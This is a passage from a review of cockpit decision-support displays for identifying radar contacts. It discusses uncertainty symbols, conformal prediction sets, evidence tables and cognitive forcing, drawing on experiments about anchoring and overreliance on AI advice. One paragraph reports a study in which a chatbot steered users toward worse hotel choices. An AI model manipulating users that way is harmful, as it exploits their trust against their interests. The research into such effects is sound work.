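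That calculation is only a rough guide, because the estimates often have margins of 10 points or more either way. The evidence for lost caution is also weaker than it looks in the table. With the box alone, the difference between the two kinds of answer at 75 metres was 19 points, and its 95% interval just included zero. With the bar and dots, the differences were near zero. The intervals for the three displays overlap widely, and the researchers don't report a direct test of whether the displays changed the difference.

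The published table also contains a mistake. For the bar at 75 metres, it reports that 39% of "enemy" answers were wrong, with an interval of 1% to 22%, which excludes the estimate. The error is probably in the interval, because the twelve estimates average about 27%, which matches the paper's overall figure for pure patterns. If the true value were in the middle of that interval, the average would be about 24%.

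The experiment can't show whether the displays slowed responses. A coding error added a variable delay of about one second to response times for distant targets but not for nearer ones, so the researchers left response times out of their analysis. They report an average of 3.3 seconds, down from 15.7 seconds in an earlier version of the task without points and other game elements. A person walking briskly covers about six metres in 3.3 seconds, so soldiers usually answered while the threat estimate was still close to its least accurate. Users who waited longer might have gained more from it.

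Pilots fighting beyond visual range can't check a contact by eye, so they are always closer to the 75-metre case. If the result holds for them, they may rely on a wavering estimate most when they have the least to check it against. The icing pilots, by contrast, could check the aid against the aircraft's behaviour.

### Faded symbols, words and moving displays

Designers can show uncertainty by changing the symbol, such as by fading or blurring it, or by adding something beside it, such as a number or an error bar. For target identification, the limited evidence favours changing the symbol. *Visualizing Uncertainty* (Kirschenbaum, Trafton and colleagues, 2013) cites an experiment by Finger and Bisantz in which degraded or blended icons helped participants identify radar contacts.

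In one target identification task, people did worse when a written confidence level accompanied a graphical sign of uncertainty than when they saw the sign alone. *Visualising Uncertainty for Decision Support* (Chung and Wark, 2016), a review for Australia's defence department that describes the task, suggests information overload as a possible reason. The labels "somewhat confident" and "highly confident" also had no overall benefit in the experiment with uninhabited vehicles. Adding a percentage to a symbol that already fades may therefore give a pilot more to read without improving the decision.

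Part of the explanation may be that a display works best when it takes the same form as the question. Kirschenbaum and colleagues tested this with 15 US submarine officers, who had to judge whether they knew another vessel's position well enough to act. Submarines mostly track other vessels by listening, which gives the direction of a sound but not its distance, so several positions can fit the same data. Some displays listed the possible solutions in a table, and others drew the uncertainty as an area on a map.

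The officers were more accurate with the map. The improvement was statistically significant only for the eight who did not teach this skill, and with the map they were almost as accurate as the seven who taught it. The researchers attribute the gain to reduced mental effort, because officers with the table had to turn numbers into a picture in their heads. A similar display could help a pilot judge where a contact might be. But identity is not a location, so the result is less useful for deciding how to show that a contact may be friendly.

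Moving displays have a mixed record. Chung and Wark conclude that animation was generally less effective than static signs in decision tasks. Kirschenbaum and colleagues describe an exception, a task of predicting when a ship would reach a pier. In the hardest conditions, an animation that grew larger or faster with uncertainty improved performance, while numbers and spatial displays did not. This result also fits the idea of matching the display to the question, since the task was about time. The moving bar and dots in the soldiers' experiment, which concerned identity, brought no clear gain.

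In their review, Chung and Wark found that users don't necessarily prefer the displays that improve their decisions, so asking pilots which version they like would not settle which one to use. They also report that showing uncertainty helped with relatively easy tasks but not with harder ones. A designer who tests a new symbol only on clear radar contacts could therefore overestimate its value for ambiguous ones.

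Fading a symbol as confidence drops could also make an important contact harder to see. A contact with a 40% chance of being a hostile fighter may need more of the pilot's attention than one that is almost certainly an airliner, but its symbol would be fainter. Gardony and colleagues raise the same concern about altering the box around a target, and they warn that a separate display beside it could add clutter. One compromise would be to keep the symbol's outline solid and let only the inside break up.

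## Does showing rival identities keep the pilot's judgment open?

A faded symbol shows a pilot that a threat call is doubtful, but not what else the contact might be. Naming the alternatives gives the pilot something specific to check. The most direct test of this idea had people estimate house prices rather than judge threat calls. Those who saw the evidence for every possible answer followed the AI less often when it was wrong than those who saw one recommendation. But the improvement seems to have come from hiding the recommendation rather than from showing the alternatives.

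Suppose a classifier gives a contact a probability of 0.55 of being a hostile fighter, 0.30 of being a friendly fighter, 0.10 of being an airliner and 0.05 of being something else. Designers could show the alternatives in three ways:

| Design | What the pilot sees |
|---|---|
| Ranked list | Hostile fighter 55%, friendly fighter 30%, airliner 10%, other 5% |
| Prediction set | Hostile fighter, friendly fighter |
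| Evidence table | Each identity, with the evidence for and against it |

A ranked list still puts the identity the classifier rates most likely at the top. A prediction set lists every identity that passes a statistical test, often without numbers or an order. An evidence table gives reasons, such as "no IFF reply" as evidence against "friendly fighter", and can leave the conclusion to the pilot.

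### How a classifier builds a prediction set

Prediction sets usually come from conformal prediction, a method that works with any classifier that scores each possible answer. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the common version, split conformal prediction. Developers hold back some labelled examples from training. Suppose they hold back 99 contacts with known identities and want sets that contain the true identity 90% of the time.

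1. They run the classifier on each of the 99 contacts, look up the probability it gave to the true identity, and subtract that from 1. A high score means the classifier did badly on that contact.
2. They sort the 99 scores from lowest to highest and use the 90th as the threshold. Suppose it is 0.75.
3. For a new contact, they subtract each identity's probability from 1 and keep every identity that scores 0.75 or less. This is the same as keeping every identity with a probability of at least 0.25.

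For the contact above, "hostile fighter" scores 0.45 and "friendly fighter" scores 0.70, so both stay. "Airliner" scores 0.90 and "other" scores 0.95, so both drop out.

In general, with $n$ labelled examples and an accepted error rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the score at rank $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$. Here that rank is 100 × 0.9 = 90. If the new contact comes from the same conditions as the other 99, its true identity's score is equally likely to hold any of the 100 ranks among all the scores. The score passes at 90 of those ranks, so the set then contains the true identity. This holds even if the classifier's probabilities aren't calibrated, but a classifier that separates the identities poorly will produce longer sets.

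### What the 90% covers

The 90% guarantee is an average over many contacts, so the sets can contain the true identity nearly always for some kinds of contact and much less often for others. It doesn't mean that a particular set has a 90% chance of containing the true identity, although Hullman and colleagues found published studies that describe it that way.

The guarantee that the sets contain the true identity for 90% of contacts is an average, so it is least reliable for hostile aircraft when they are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 contacts are hostile. If the sets contain the true identity for 33% of those and 93% of the other 950, they still meet the guarantee, but they omit the true identity for two in three hostile contacts. Developers can calibrate for each group separately, but that needs more labelled data.

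How much a gap like this hurts depends on what the pilot knows beyond the classifier's output. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) simulated an expert who always picks the right answer if the set contains it, so that only coverage matters, and a user who picks at random from the set, so that its length also matters a great deal. A pilot with a good view of the traffic and a controller on the radio is closer to the expert, while one with only the classifier's output is closer to the random picker and would choose correctly from a set of two about half the time, provided the set contained the true identity.

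Hullman and colleagues cite work showing that prediction sets suit people who want to guard against the worst outcome. This suggests that a pilot should hold fire if the set contains any identity that isn't hostile. If developers calibrated the sets on friendly contacts alone, this rule would still fail to protect about one friendly aircraft in ten at 90% coverage, and about one in a hundred at 99%. But raising the coverage would also put "friendly" into the sets of more enemy aircraft, and the pilot would let more of them go. A 99% guarantee needs at least 99 labelled friendly contacts, and 99.9% needs 999. An air force can record its own aircraft much more easily than an enemy's, so a guarantee for friendly aircraft may be the most practical one to offer.

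All these guarantees fail when conditions change, because the new contact no longer has an equal chance of taking each of the 100 places. For example, the confidence of the Air Force's targeting program stayed at 90% when most of its answers were wrong. If one identity has 90%, no other can have more than 10%, so a cutoff of 25% would leave only one identity in the set. The pilot would see an identification that looked certain but was usually wrong.

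In a milder case, the sets at least get longer. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024) tested sets built to contain the right label 95% of the time on photographs degraded with blur, snow or frost. For hard photographs, the median set grew from 15 labels to between 41 and 63, out of a possible 1,000. That would warn a user that something was wrong, but the sets now contained the right label only about 80% of the time. Some newer methods adjust the threshold after each miss, but they need the true answer soon after each case, and pilots rarely learn it that quickly.

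### Do prediction sets improve decisions?

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024), the best controlled trial so far, found that prediction sets improved people's accuracy. Each of the 450 participants did one of three tasks: naming an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, judging the emotion in an online comment, or deciding what kind of thing a name in a sentence referred to. For each task, one group had no aid, another saw the AI's three most likely answers, and a third saw a prediction set. The three-answer lists and the sets contained the right answer about equally often, and neither showed the AI's ranking or probabilities.

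The gains in this table are in standard deviations, where 0.5 is usually considered a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

| Task | Average set length | Gain over three-answer list | Gain over no aid | AI's first choice alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 1.7 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 83% right |
| Emotions | 2.5 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 67% right |
| Names | 1.8 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 91% right |

People did better with the sets than with the fixed lists on every task. Cresswell and colleagues give two possible reasons, which the trial could not separate. The sets were shorter on average, and a set's length showed how unsure the AI was.

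But the sets' advantage over the other conditions was largest when they contained only one answer. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from narrowing the choice when the AI is sure, which is the opposite of keeping judgment open. People did worse when a set contained several answers, though those examples were also harder.

People with prediction sets also did worse than the AI's first choice on two of the three tasks. On the emotion task, they were right 59% of the time, while someone who always gave the AI's first choice would have been right 67% of the time. Hiding the order of the answers may have protected people from anchoring, but it also kept them from knowing which answer was the AI's first choice.

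Sets had no consistent effect on speed. People with sets were much faster than the other groups at classifying names, but speeds did not differ significantly on the other two tasks, and on the emotion task the group with no aid was fastest on average. Nobody had a time limit. Reading several options takes time, which can cancel out the time a shortlist saves.

The experiment with degraded photographs gave more mixed results. Its 600 participants received either no aid, the AI's first choice, its top ten choices with their probabilities, or a prediction set. On easy photographs, people shown prediction sets were no more accurate than people given the other two aids, and were sometimes less accurate. Prediction sets had some advantage on degraded photographs, especially when the sets were short.

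The choice of photographs probably favored the sets. For the hard, degraded photographs in the test, the AI's first choice was right for 1 in 20, its top ten included the right label for 8 in 20, and the sets included it for 18 in 20. But those sets averaged about 60 labels. A threat classifier may have only a handful of broad identities, so a short ranked list would cover most of them and a set would add less.

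### The Navy's display after the Vincennes shootdown

The US Navy tried evidence tables long before prediction sets became popular. After the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the Navy started a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress. *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) traces the programme to two opposite mistakes. The commander of the Vincennes fired at the airliner because he believed it was a threat, while the commander of the USS Stark had held fire against an approaching aircraft he believed was harmless, and members of his crew died when it attacked.

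Ships near a coast often get data that fit several explanations. Officers generally don't consider an aircraft above 20,000 feet a threat and worry more about one below 10,000 feet, but many aircraft fly in between. An aircraft that ignores radio warnings may be attacking, may be harassing the ship, or may lack a radio that can receive them. An officer with complete data would use about twelve such clues, and two or three of them rarely settle the question.

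In the programme's early tests, experienced officers sometimes kept their first assessment of a contact regardless of new information, which is close to anchoring. They also misremembered basic facts, such as whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes the display that the Navy's researchers built in response. The display was for a ship's commanding officer and tactical action officer, who assess threats and decide how to respond.

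One panel, called "basis for assessment", showed whether the system had classified a selected contact as a threat, a non-threat or unknown. It listed the evidence for and against that assessment, and the assumptions an officer would have to make to accept it. Officers could also see how well the same data fitted the other assessments. If the system classified an aircraft as a threat, for example, the panel might list the assumption that the aircraft was carrying a weapon, and the officer could send a friendly aircraft to check.

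Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison explain in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* that people tend to form only a few hypotheses from early data and find it hard to add more, even when later data contradict them. The researchers expected the panel to help because it showed the officer the contrary evidence and which data were missing.

Eight expert Navy teams tested an earlier version of the display. Each team ran four simulated peacekeeping missions crowded with ambiguous aircraft, two with its usual displays alone and two with this display added. With the added display, the teams identified significantly more of the important contacts in the early and middle parts of a mission and were significantly more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats. They also spent less time passing sensor data to each other by voice. The number of contacts they warned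 or illuminated with radar didn't change. Officers were looking at the display in 66% of checks made at one-minute intervals, and rated its usefulness at 5.97 out of 7.

These are good results for the display as a whole, but they show little about the effect of the evidence panel. The display also had panels for a contact's flight history, its current data and the actions due against it, and officers used those more. Morrison and colleagues lacked the resources to test each panel separately. They write that the evidence panel makes mistaken attacks on friendly and neutral aircraft less likely, but they base this on the officers' high ratings rather than a count of such attacks. The increase in defensive action could also reflect a greater readiness to treat any contact as a threat.

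Another panel used coloured squares to show how well a contact's data matched the typical values for known threats. It came close to a direct comparison of hypotheses. But officers disliked it and didn't use it as intended, so the researchers dropped it from the next version.

Officers may have used the evidence panel less because of how they work. An earlier analysis found that 87% of their information exchanges when assessing a situation involved matching events to familiar patterns. Only 12% involved building an explanation for events that didn't fit, which is the task the panel supports. Officers said the panel helped substantially when the data conflicted and they had time to read it. A fighter pilot will often have conflicting data but less time to read the panel.

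### Displays that explain rather than advise

In the 1990s, Selcon, Bunting and colleagues studied cockpit displays that explain a threat without telling the pilot what to do about it. In *Validation of the Explanatory Concept for Decision Support in Air-to-Air Combat*, a 1997 trial, military pilots fought each other beyond visual range in a simulator. One version of the display showed the zones from which each side's missiles were likely to succeed. Another showed only the enemy's zones, and a third showed none.

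Pilots attacked best and understood the situation best when they could see both sides' zones, but they evaded best when they could see only the enemy's. Adding accurate, relevant information therefore helped with one decision and not the other. A table of evidence about a contact's identity could have a similar effect if, for instance, it gave more space to signs of hostility than to signs of friendliness. The trial didn't test this, because every pilot knew that the other aircraft was an enemy.

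Explanations also help only if pilots can tell when the explanations are wrong. In two related experiments with simulated air-combat displays, participants failed to identify incorrect written explanations of a threat. They also remembered hostile aircraft less well when the display explained the threat than when it showed only the threat's type, speed and direction. A pilot who can't check a table entry such as "flight profile matches an attack" has to take it on trust, much like the threat call itself.

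A computer's first suggestion can also make people less likely to look for alternatives. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) found that flight planners tended to lean toward such a suggestion. By contrast, Decision Science Consortium, a research company, reported that users of an expert system typically worked out their own solutions, often with different criteria from the system's, and then questioned its answer. The company recommended displays that make it easy to compare a few selected alternatives. The difference may depend on whether a person already has an answer in mind, since a planner without one has nothing to compare the computer's suggestion with.

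### Evidence without a recommendation

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes a more radical change, in which the AI usually makes no recommendation. Miller calls this evaluative AI, and others call it hypothesis-driven support. The system filters out unlikely options and shows the rest. The user picks one to examine, the system gives the evidence for and against it, and the user decides. In Miller's example, an AI cuts seven possible skin conditions to three and lets the doctor explore them. A pilot could likewise select "friendly fighter" and see that the contact is on a planned return route but has not answered an IFF query.

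Miller argues that an explanation attached to a single recommendation mostly works as persuasion. An experiment in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) fits this view. People relied more on an AI's prediction when it came with an explanation, but much of the increase was on wrong predictions, and their accuracy did not meaningfully change.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the proposal with 302 people, who judged whether 12 houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. The AI was wrong about six of the houses. Its evidence consisted of features such as a house's age and location, each with a weight for every price:

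$$\text{weight} = \log\frac{P(\text{feature} \mid \text{this price})}{P(\text{feature} \mid \text{any other price})}$$

A positive weight supports that price, and a negative one counts against it. The same formula works for identifying aircraft. If a controller's report is five times as likely for a friendly contact as for any other, its weight for "friendly" is +1.6. If silence in reply to an IFF query is three times as likely for any other contact, its weight for "friendly" is −1.1, and the two weights total +0.5. Adding weights assumes the pieces of evidence are independent. A power failure like the one that probably silenced the Tornado's IFF would stop replies in both modes, so counting each missing reply separately would exaggerate the case against "friendly".

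Le and colleagues compared three displays. In the last two, people couldn't see the AI's answer, so "followed" and "rejected" mean only that their own answers matched the AI's or didn't.

| What people saw | Followed the AI when it was wrong | Rejected the AI when it was right |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer and the evidence for it | 74% | 18% |
| The same evidence without the answer | 54% | 41% |
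| The evidence for all three prices, without the answer | 53% | 24% |

Hiding the AI's answer accounts for almost all of the fall in overreliance. Showing the evidence for all three prices made no further difference to overreliance, but it helped people agree with the AI when it was right. Without the alternatives, people had trouble working out which price the evidence supported, and many ignored the evidence. A cockpit display that lists "hostile fighter, 55%" first keeps the recommendation in view, so it may reduce overreliance less than this experiment suggests.

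Replacing the recommendation with a full evidence table also works better when the AI is often wrong. People with the table followed wrong advice 21 percentage points less often than the first group, but they rejected right advice 7 points more often. If these rates stayed the same for a more accurate AI, and everyone who stopped following wrong advice found the right answer, the table would produce more correct answers only if the AI was right less than about 76% of the time. Some of those people would pick another wrong answer, so the real limit would be lower. A pilot could still prefer the table with an AI above that limit if shooting a friend is much worse than letting an enemy go.

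The overall gain in the experiment was small. Le and colleagues used the Brier score, which squares the gap between a person's stated confidence and the result, so lower is better. People with the full evidence table averaged 0.27, and those with the recommendation averaged 0.29. Both averages are worse than the 0.25 someone would have scored by putting 50% on every answer. The houses were a hard test because the researchers had chosen them so that the AI was wrong half the time.

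The table took no longer to use, with every group averaging about 18 minutes. That is some reassurance about workload, but it shows little about a decision a pilot must make in seconds. Miller himself expects this kind of support to demand more mental effort, and says people may dislike it or ignore the evidence.

Most later work on the idea has been in medicine. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents a tool that shows the evidence for and against different skin-cancer diagnoses, and *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice* (2025) applies the same approach in a clinical case study. Doctors can usually re-examine a patient or order a test, so the approach may suit them better than it suits pilots in a fight.

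### How the alternatives can mislead

Miller warns that a display of probabilities may fix people's attention on the most likely option, just as a recommendation does. But removing the numbers hides how strong new evidence must be to make another identity more likely. With "hostile fighter" at 55% and "friendly fighter" at 30%, new evidence has to favour "friendly" by a factor of more than 1.8 before it becomes the more likely of the two. A pilot who sees only the two names can't know this, because the display would look the same if the percentages were swapped.

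The true identity may also be missing from the display. In the worked example, the cut removes "airliner", which is what the Vincennes shot down. If the classifier's probabilities are right, one in ten contacts like this one is an airliner, and a pilot who sees "hostile fighter, friendly fighter" may stop considering that possibility. In the trial by Cresswell and colleagues, participants chose an answer from the set between 92% and 99% of the time, depending on the task. This was close to how often they had been told the set would contain the right answer. They seem to have taken the stated coverage seriously, but they couldn't use it to identify which sets lacked the right answer.

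Even a complete evidence table can mislead. In the experiment by Le and colleagues, one house had a high true price, but all the evidence supported "medium" and there was strong evidence against "high". In a follow-up study where people explained their choices, everyone who saw the full table for that house chose "medium". An opponent could deliberately produce a similarly misleading table by copying friendly emissions.

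Intelligence analysts also compare hypotheses in a structured way, with mixed results. In a 1988 study by Tolcott and Marvin, cited by Hutchins and colleagues, army analysts showed less confirmation bias when their displays made clear how uncertain the locations of enemy units were. This supports showing uncertainty more than it supports comparing hypotheses side by side.

Keeping an open mind about every option may not be the right goal. Miller describes a study of trainee anaesthetists (Rudolph, 2003) in which the best decisions came from those who quickly settled on one explanation and then looked for evidence against it. Those who fixed on their first idea did poorly, and those who stayed open to all the options did not do much better. If pilots work the same way, a display might help more by showing the check most likely to prove the current call wrong, such as a query in the other IFF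 mode, than by giving equal space to four identities.

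## Does making the pilot think first reduce anchoring?

Cognitive forcing reduces how often people follow wrong advice, but the evidence that it makes them more accurate overall is weak. In the best-known experiment, total accuracy did not change, probably because people also followed right advice a little less. In a test with veterinary radiologists, answering before seeing the AI's output reduced its influence, but they then almost never changed their first answers.

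### Five ways to make someone think

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces cognitive forcing to medicine and aviation. Its examples include checklists, "diagnostic time-outs" and a rule that a doctor must consider an alternative before accepting a diagnosis. An AI's advice can come with similar steps:

| Form | What happens to the anchor | Possible cockpit version |
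|---|---|---|
| Answer first | The pilot judges the contact with no AI call to anchor on, but may anchor on their own answer | The pilot marks the contact hostile, friendly or unknown, and then the call appears |
| Reveal on request | There is no anchor until the pilot asks, but a pilot who asks at once gets the usual one | The pilot presses a button to see the call |
| Delay | The pilot has time to form a view but doesn't have to | The track and sensor data appear first, and the call follows some seconds later |
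| Give a reason | The call is already visible, so the anchor stays, but the pilot has to look for evidence | The pilot selects the evidence for the call, such as "no IFF reply", before accepting it |
| Evidence without a verdict | The pilot never sees a call, though the choice of evidence can still favour one answer | The display lists IFF results, emissions and flight profile but no identity |

The last form is the one that reduced overreliance in the house-price experiment.

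An ordinary consent switch doesn't make the pilot think first. It stops the system from acting alone, because the pilot must authorise actions such as firing at a contact the system has called hostile. But the pilot presses it after seeing the call, when the anchor is already in place, and can do so without looking at any evidence. If a pilot consents to 100 calls in a row, nobody can tell from the log whether they checked every contact or none.

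A step that requires an independent judgment must have the pilot answer an open question, such as "what is this contact?", before seeing the AI's call. The pilot's answer can then differ from the AI's. A pilot who hasn't looked at the evidence would have to guess, and an instructor could spot the guessing from the errors.

### Wrong advice about carbohydrates

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of these forms online with 199 American adults. For each photographed meal, participants picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and then a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour, each from a list of about ten. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them with estimates of carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity. For a quarter of the meals, it suggested replacing the wrong ingredient because it failed to recognise the one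 with the most carbohydrates.

Each participant used two designs, with 12 scored meals in each. One design had no AI. Two showed the AI's advice at once, and one of these added a confidence figure when the AI was unsure. The three forcing designs hid the advice behind a button, asked for an answer before showing it, or made people wait 30 seconds for it. The researchers found no significant differences among the three forcing designs, or between the two that showed advice at once, and report pooled figures. These are for choosing the right ingredient to remove:

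| | No AI | Advice at once | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right choice, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right choice when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right choice when the AI was right (estimate) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

Buçinca and colleagues don't report the last row, but it follows roughly from the others because the AI was right on three quarters of the meals. For the forcing designs, the calculation is

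$$\frac{0.57 - 0.25 \times 0.27}{0.75} \approx 0.67$$

Forcing therefore gained 19 points when the AI was wrong and lost about 5 when it was right. The AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so the two effects nearly cancelled out. The 5-point loss is small enough that it could be due to chance.

Forcing also removed only part of the harm from wrong advice. People with no AI chose correctly on 49% of the meals that the AI got wrong, while people in the forcing designs chose correctly on 27% of them.

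The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from less anchoring. Comparing people who answered first with people who saw the same advice immediately would test that, but the pooled figures also include people who had 30 extra seconds to think and people who saw the advice only if they pressed a button. Someone who never pressed it could not have anchored on a wrong suggestion, but would also have missed the right ones.

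People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). They also rated them slightly lower on trust and on wanting to use the system, but these differences were not significant. Across the experiment, people who liked and trusted the AI more did worse when it was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues see a trade-off between how acceptable a design is and how well it works. But part of the link between trust and performance may exist because people who noticed the AI's mistakes then trusted it less.

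The researchers also split participants by need for cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys mental effort. Forcing reduced how often people followed wrong advice from 77% to 57% among high scorers and from 50% to 37% among low scorers, though the drop among low scorers was not significant. The researchers conclude that forcing mainly helped the high scorers. But when the AI was wrong, correct choices of the ingredient to remove rose by similar amounts, 21 points among high scorers and 17 among low scorers. The gap was wider for the whole task, which also required picking the best replacement. Accuracy on the whole task when the AI was wrong rose from 2% to 11% among high scorers and from 3% to 6% among low scorers.

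Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* suggests that forcing may be easier to accept in high-stakes fields because of the kind of people who work there. The experiment gives some reason to doubt this, since high scorers trusted and liked the forcing designs significantly less than the designs that showed advice immediately, while low scorers rated both about the same.

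### Radiologists who answered before the AI

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) varied only when experts saw the AI's output. Nineteen veterinary radiologists checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's output together with the image. The other eight recorded provisional answers, then saw the output and could revise. The AI gave a percentage for each finding and marked those at 60% or more with a red triangle.

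Radiologists who saw the AI's output immediately agreed with it on 91% of findings, compared with 89% for those who answered first. The difference is small partly because most findings were absent and neither the AI nor the radiologists reported them. When the AI flagged a finding, the radiologists who saw its output immediately reported that finding in 71% of cases, compared with 65% for those who answered first.

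The results around the 60% threshold are better evidence of anchoring. Findings just below and just above it had nearly the same AI confidence, but only those above it got a triangle:

| AI confidence | Reported when the AI's output came at once | Reported when radiologists answered first |
|---|---|---|
| 55–59%, no triangle | 20% | 25% |
| 60–65%, triangle | 48% | 40% |

The rate rose by 28 points when radiologists saw the output immediately and by 15 points when they answered before seeing it. Those who answered first rarely revised their answers, so most of their 15-point rise must reflect differences between the X-rays. The triangle probably caused much of the remaining 13 points. A red "hostile" symbol that appears when a probability passes a threshold could affect a pilot the same way.

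Anchoring was weak for findings that needed immediate care. Radiologists reported 67% of flagged critical findings when they saw the output at once and 65% when they answered first. For other flagged findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have put more effort into critical findings. This suggests that pilots might anchor less on a threat call than on something trivial, but the evidence is less secure because the researchers did this analysis after seeing the main results. The radiologists also had much more time than a pilot would, averaging about three minutes per image.

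### Rejecting more of the right calls

The radiologists' results support the objection that forcing makes people reject right advice as well as wrong advice. On findings where experts usually agree, radiologists who answered first were right 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for those who saw its output at once. But when the AI was right, those who answered first were right 94% of the time, compared with 96% for the others. Because the AI was right on 94% of all findings, answering first brought no overall gain, with total accuracy of 90% compared with 91%.

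If forcing adds $g$ points of accuracy when the AI is wrong and costs $l$ points when it is right, it raises total accuracy only if the AI's own accuracy $a$ is below a limit:

$$a < \frac{g}{g + l}$$

The limit is about 79% using the meal figures and 67% using the X-ray figures. Both estimates are rough because they rest on small differences and assume people would respond the same way regardless of how accurate the AI was.

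If following a wrong call is $k$ times as harmful as rejecting a right one, the limit becomes $kg/(kg + l)$. With $k = 4$, it rises to 94% for the meals and 89% for the X-rays. Forcing the pilot to think first therefore makes more sense before a shot at a contact that could be friendly than during a warning of an incoming missile.

Other interface changes can have the same drawback. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested different ways of presenting AI advice, rather than forcing, and found that the presentation changed how often people followed the AI but not how well they told right advice from wrong. Overall, people rejected 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the right advice.

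### Attachment to a first answer

Answering first can also make people anchor on their own answer instead of the AI's. The eight radiologists who answered first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, or 5% of those that disagreed with the AI. The AI was more accurate than they were, so they probably should have changed more. When they saw a finding that the AI hadn't flagged, they also wanted a colleague's opinion less often, in 6% of cases compared with 11% for radiologists who saw the AI's output at once. These rates varied a lot from person to person. In a cockpit, the equivalent would be a pilot who disagrees with the threat call and doesn't ask the controller.

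Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, likewise found that psychologists trusted and accepted an AI's triage recommendations more when these matched their own judgment. This is partly reasonable, because two fairly independent judges are more likely to be right when they agree. It becomes a problem when people dismiss advice mainly because it conflicts with their existing view.

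In *Engaging with AI*, answering first gave people little protection against bad advice. All 108 participants made decisions about meals for someone with diabetes on their own before seeing the AI's suggestion. They gave up 94 of their 203 right answers (46%) when the AI was wrong, and corrected 200 of their 481 wrong answers (42%) when it was right.

The radiologists were judging familiar kinds of images, which may explain why they held on to their answers. Pilots are also experts, but when looking at a faint radar contact they may be much less certain of their first answer than a radiologist looking at an X-ray. A display could let pilots record "unknown" as an answer so that they don't have to commit to a guess.

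### Pauses, written replies and partial explanations

Some recent results suggest that people need time to think more than they need protection from the AI's first answer. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports an experiment in which people whose trust in the AI was above 8 out of 10 had to wait ten seconds after seeing its recommendation before they could decide. They relied on the AI more appropriately and made more accurate decisions. The recommendation stayed visible during the pause, so the pause couldn't have removed the anchor.

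In the same experiment, participants saw an "AI is thinking" message for ten seconds before the recommendation when their trust was below 5. This didn't help, but it was meant to make sceptical people take the advice more seriously, so it is weak evidence about whether a delay protects people who trust the AI too much. A cockpit system would also need to estimate the pilot's trust before using either kind of pause.

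Reflective questions have done less well. In *Engaging with AI*, one group answered AI-generated questions about each suggestion, and another entered their own feedback. Neither step raised accuracy significantly. With 18 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

Asking for a written response also brought no clear benefit in *AI Watchdog* (2026), where 150 people talked to a chatbot that steered them towards poor choices, such as a hotel with a lower rating and a higher price. Without a warning, people took the option it promoted 72% of the time. A warning shown at the relevant moment reduced this to 54%. When people also had to write a reply to the warning, the rate was 63%, not significantly different from either of the other rates. The researchers suggest that writing may have taken attention away from the chatbot's message, but they didn't measure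 attention. Resisting a manipulative chatbot is very different from identifying an aircraft, but the result is a reason to try a simple warning before also asking pilots to fill in a form.

Partial explanations are a milder kind of forcing, because they leave the user to finish the reasoning. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested them with 264 people who looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 who corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions, but according to *AI Watchdog*, full explanations reduced it more. A possible reason is that people choose strategically whether to engage with an explanation, as *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making* argues. A full explanation that makes an error quick to spot may then help more than a partial one that takes work to complete. So for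 a threat call, "Mode 4: no reply; Mode 1: not queried" may be more useful than a prompt asking the pilot to work out which check is missing.

### When the prompt becomes a reflex

Pilots who see the same prompt on every contact may learn to respond without thinking critically. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) argues that repeated prompts may lose their effect in this way. It also warns that people who reflect only when a system prompts them may not develop the habit of reflecting on their own. The paper does not measure either effect.

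The experiments on forcing were too short to show whether it works over long use. Buçinca's participants scored 12 meals with each design and Fogliato's radiologists saw 40 images, whereas a pilot might repeat the step hundreds of times in training. The pilot could learn to mark every contact "unknown", press the reveal button at once, or pick the top reason on the list, which would make the step no better than a consent switch. Instructors could test for this by planting wrong calls in a simulator after months of use and checking whether pilots still catch them.

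Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision, which would also slow habituation. Choosing those cases by the AI's uncertainty would miss the worst calls of a system that is confident and wrong, like the Air Force's targeting program. Designers could instead reserve forcing for calls that might lead to a shot at a friendly or civilian aircraft, whatever the AI's confidence.

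### Systems that speak only when they disagree

A critiquing system reverses the usual order and lets the user judge first. According to a technical report from DRDC Valcartier, a Canadian defence research centre, the system takes a description of the problem and the user's partial or final answer, then critiques that answer. The report recommends this approach where users are unwilling to give up decisions to a machine. A critiquing system can also work with limited knowledge, since it can detect a problem with an answer without solving the whole case.

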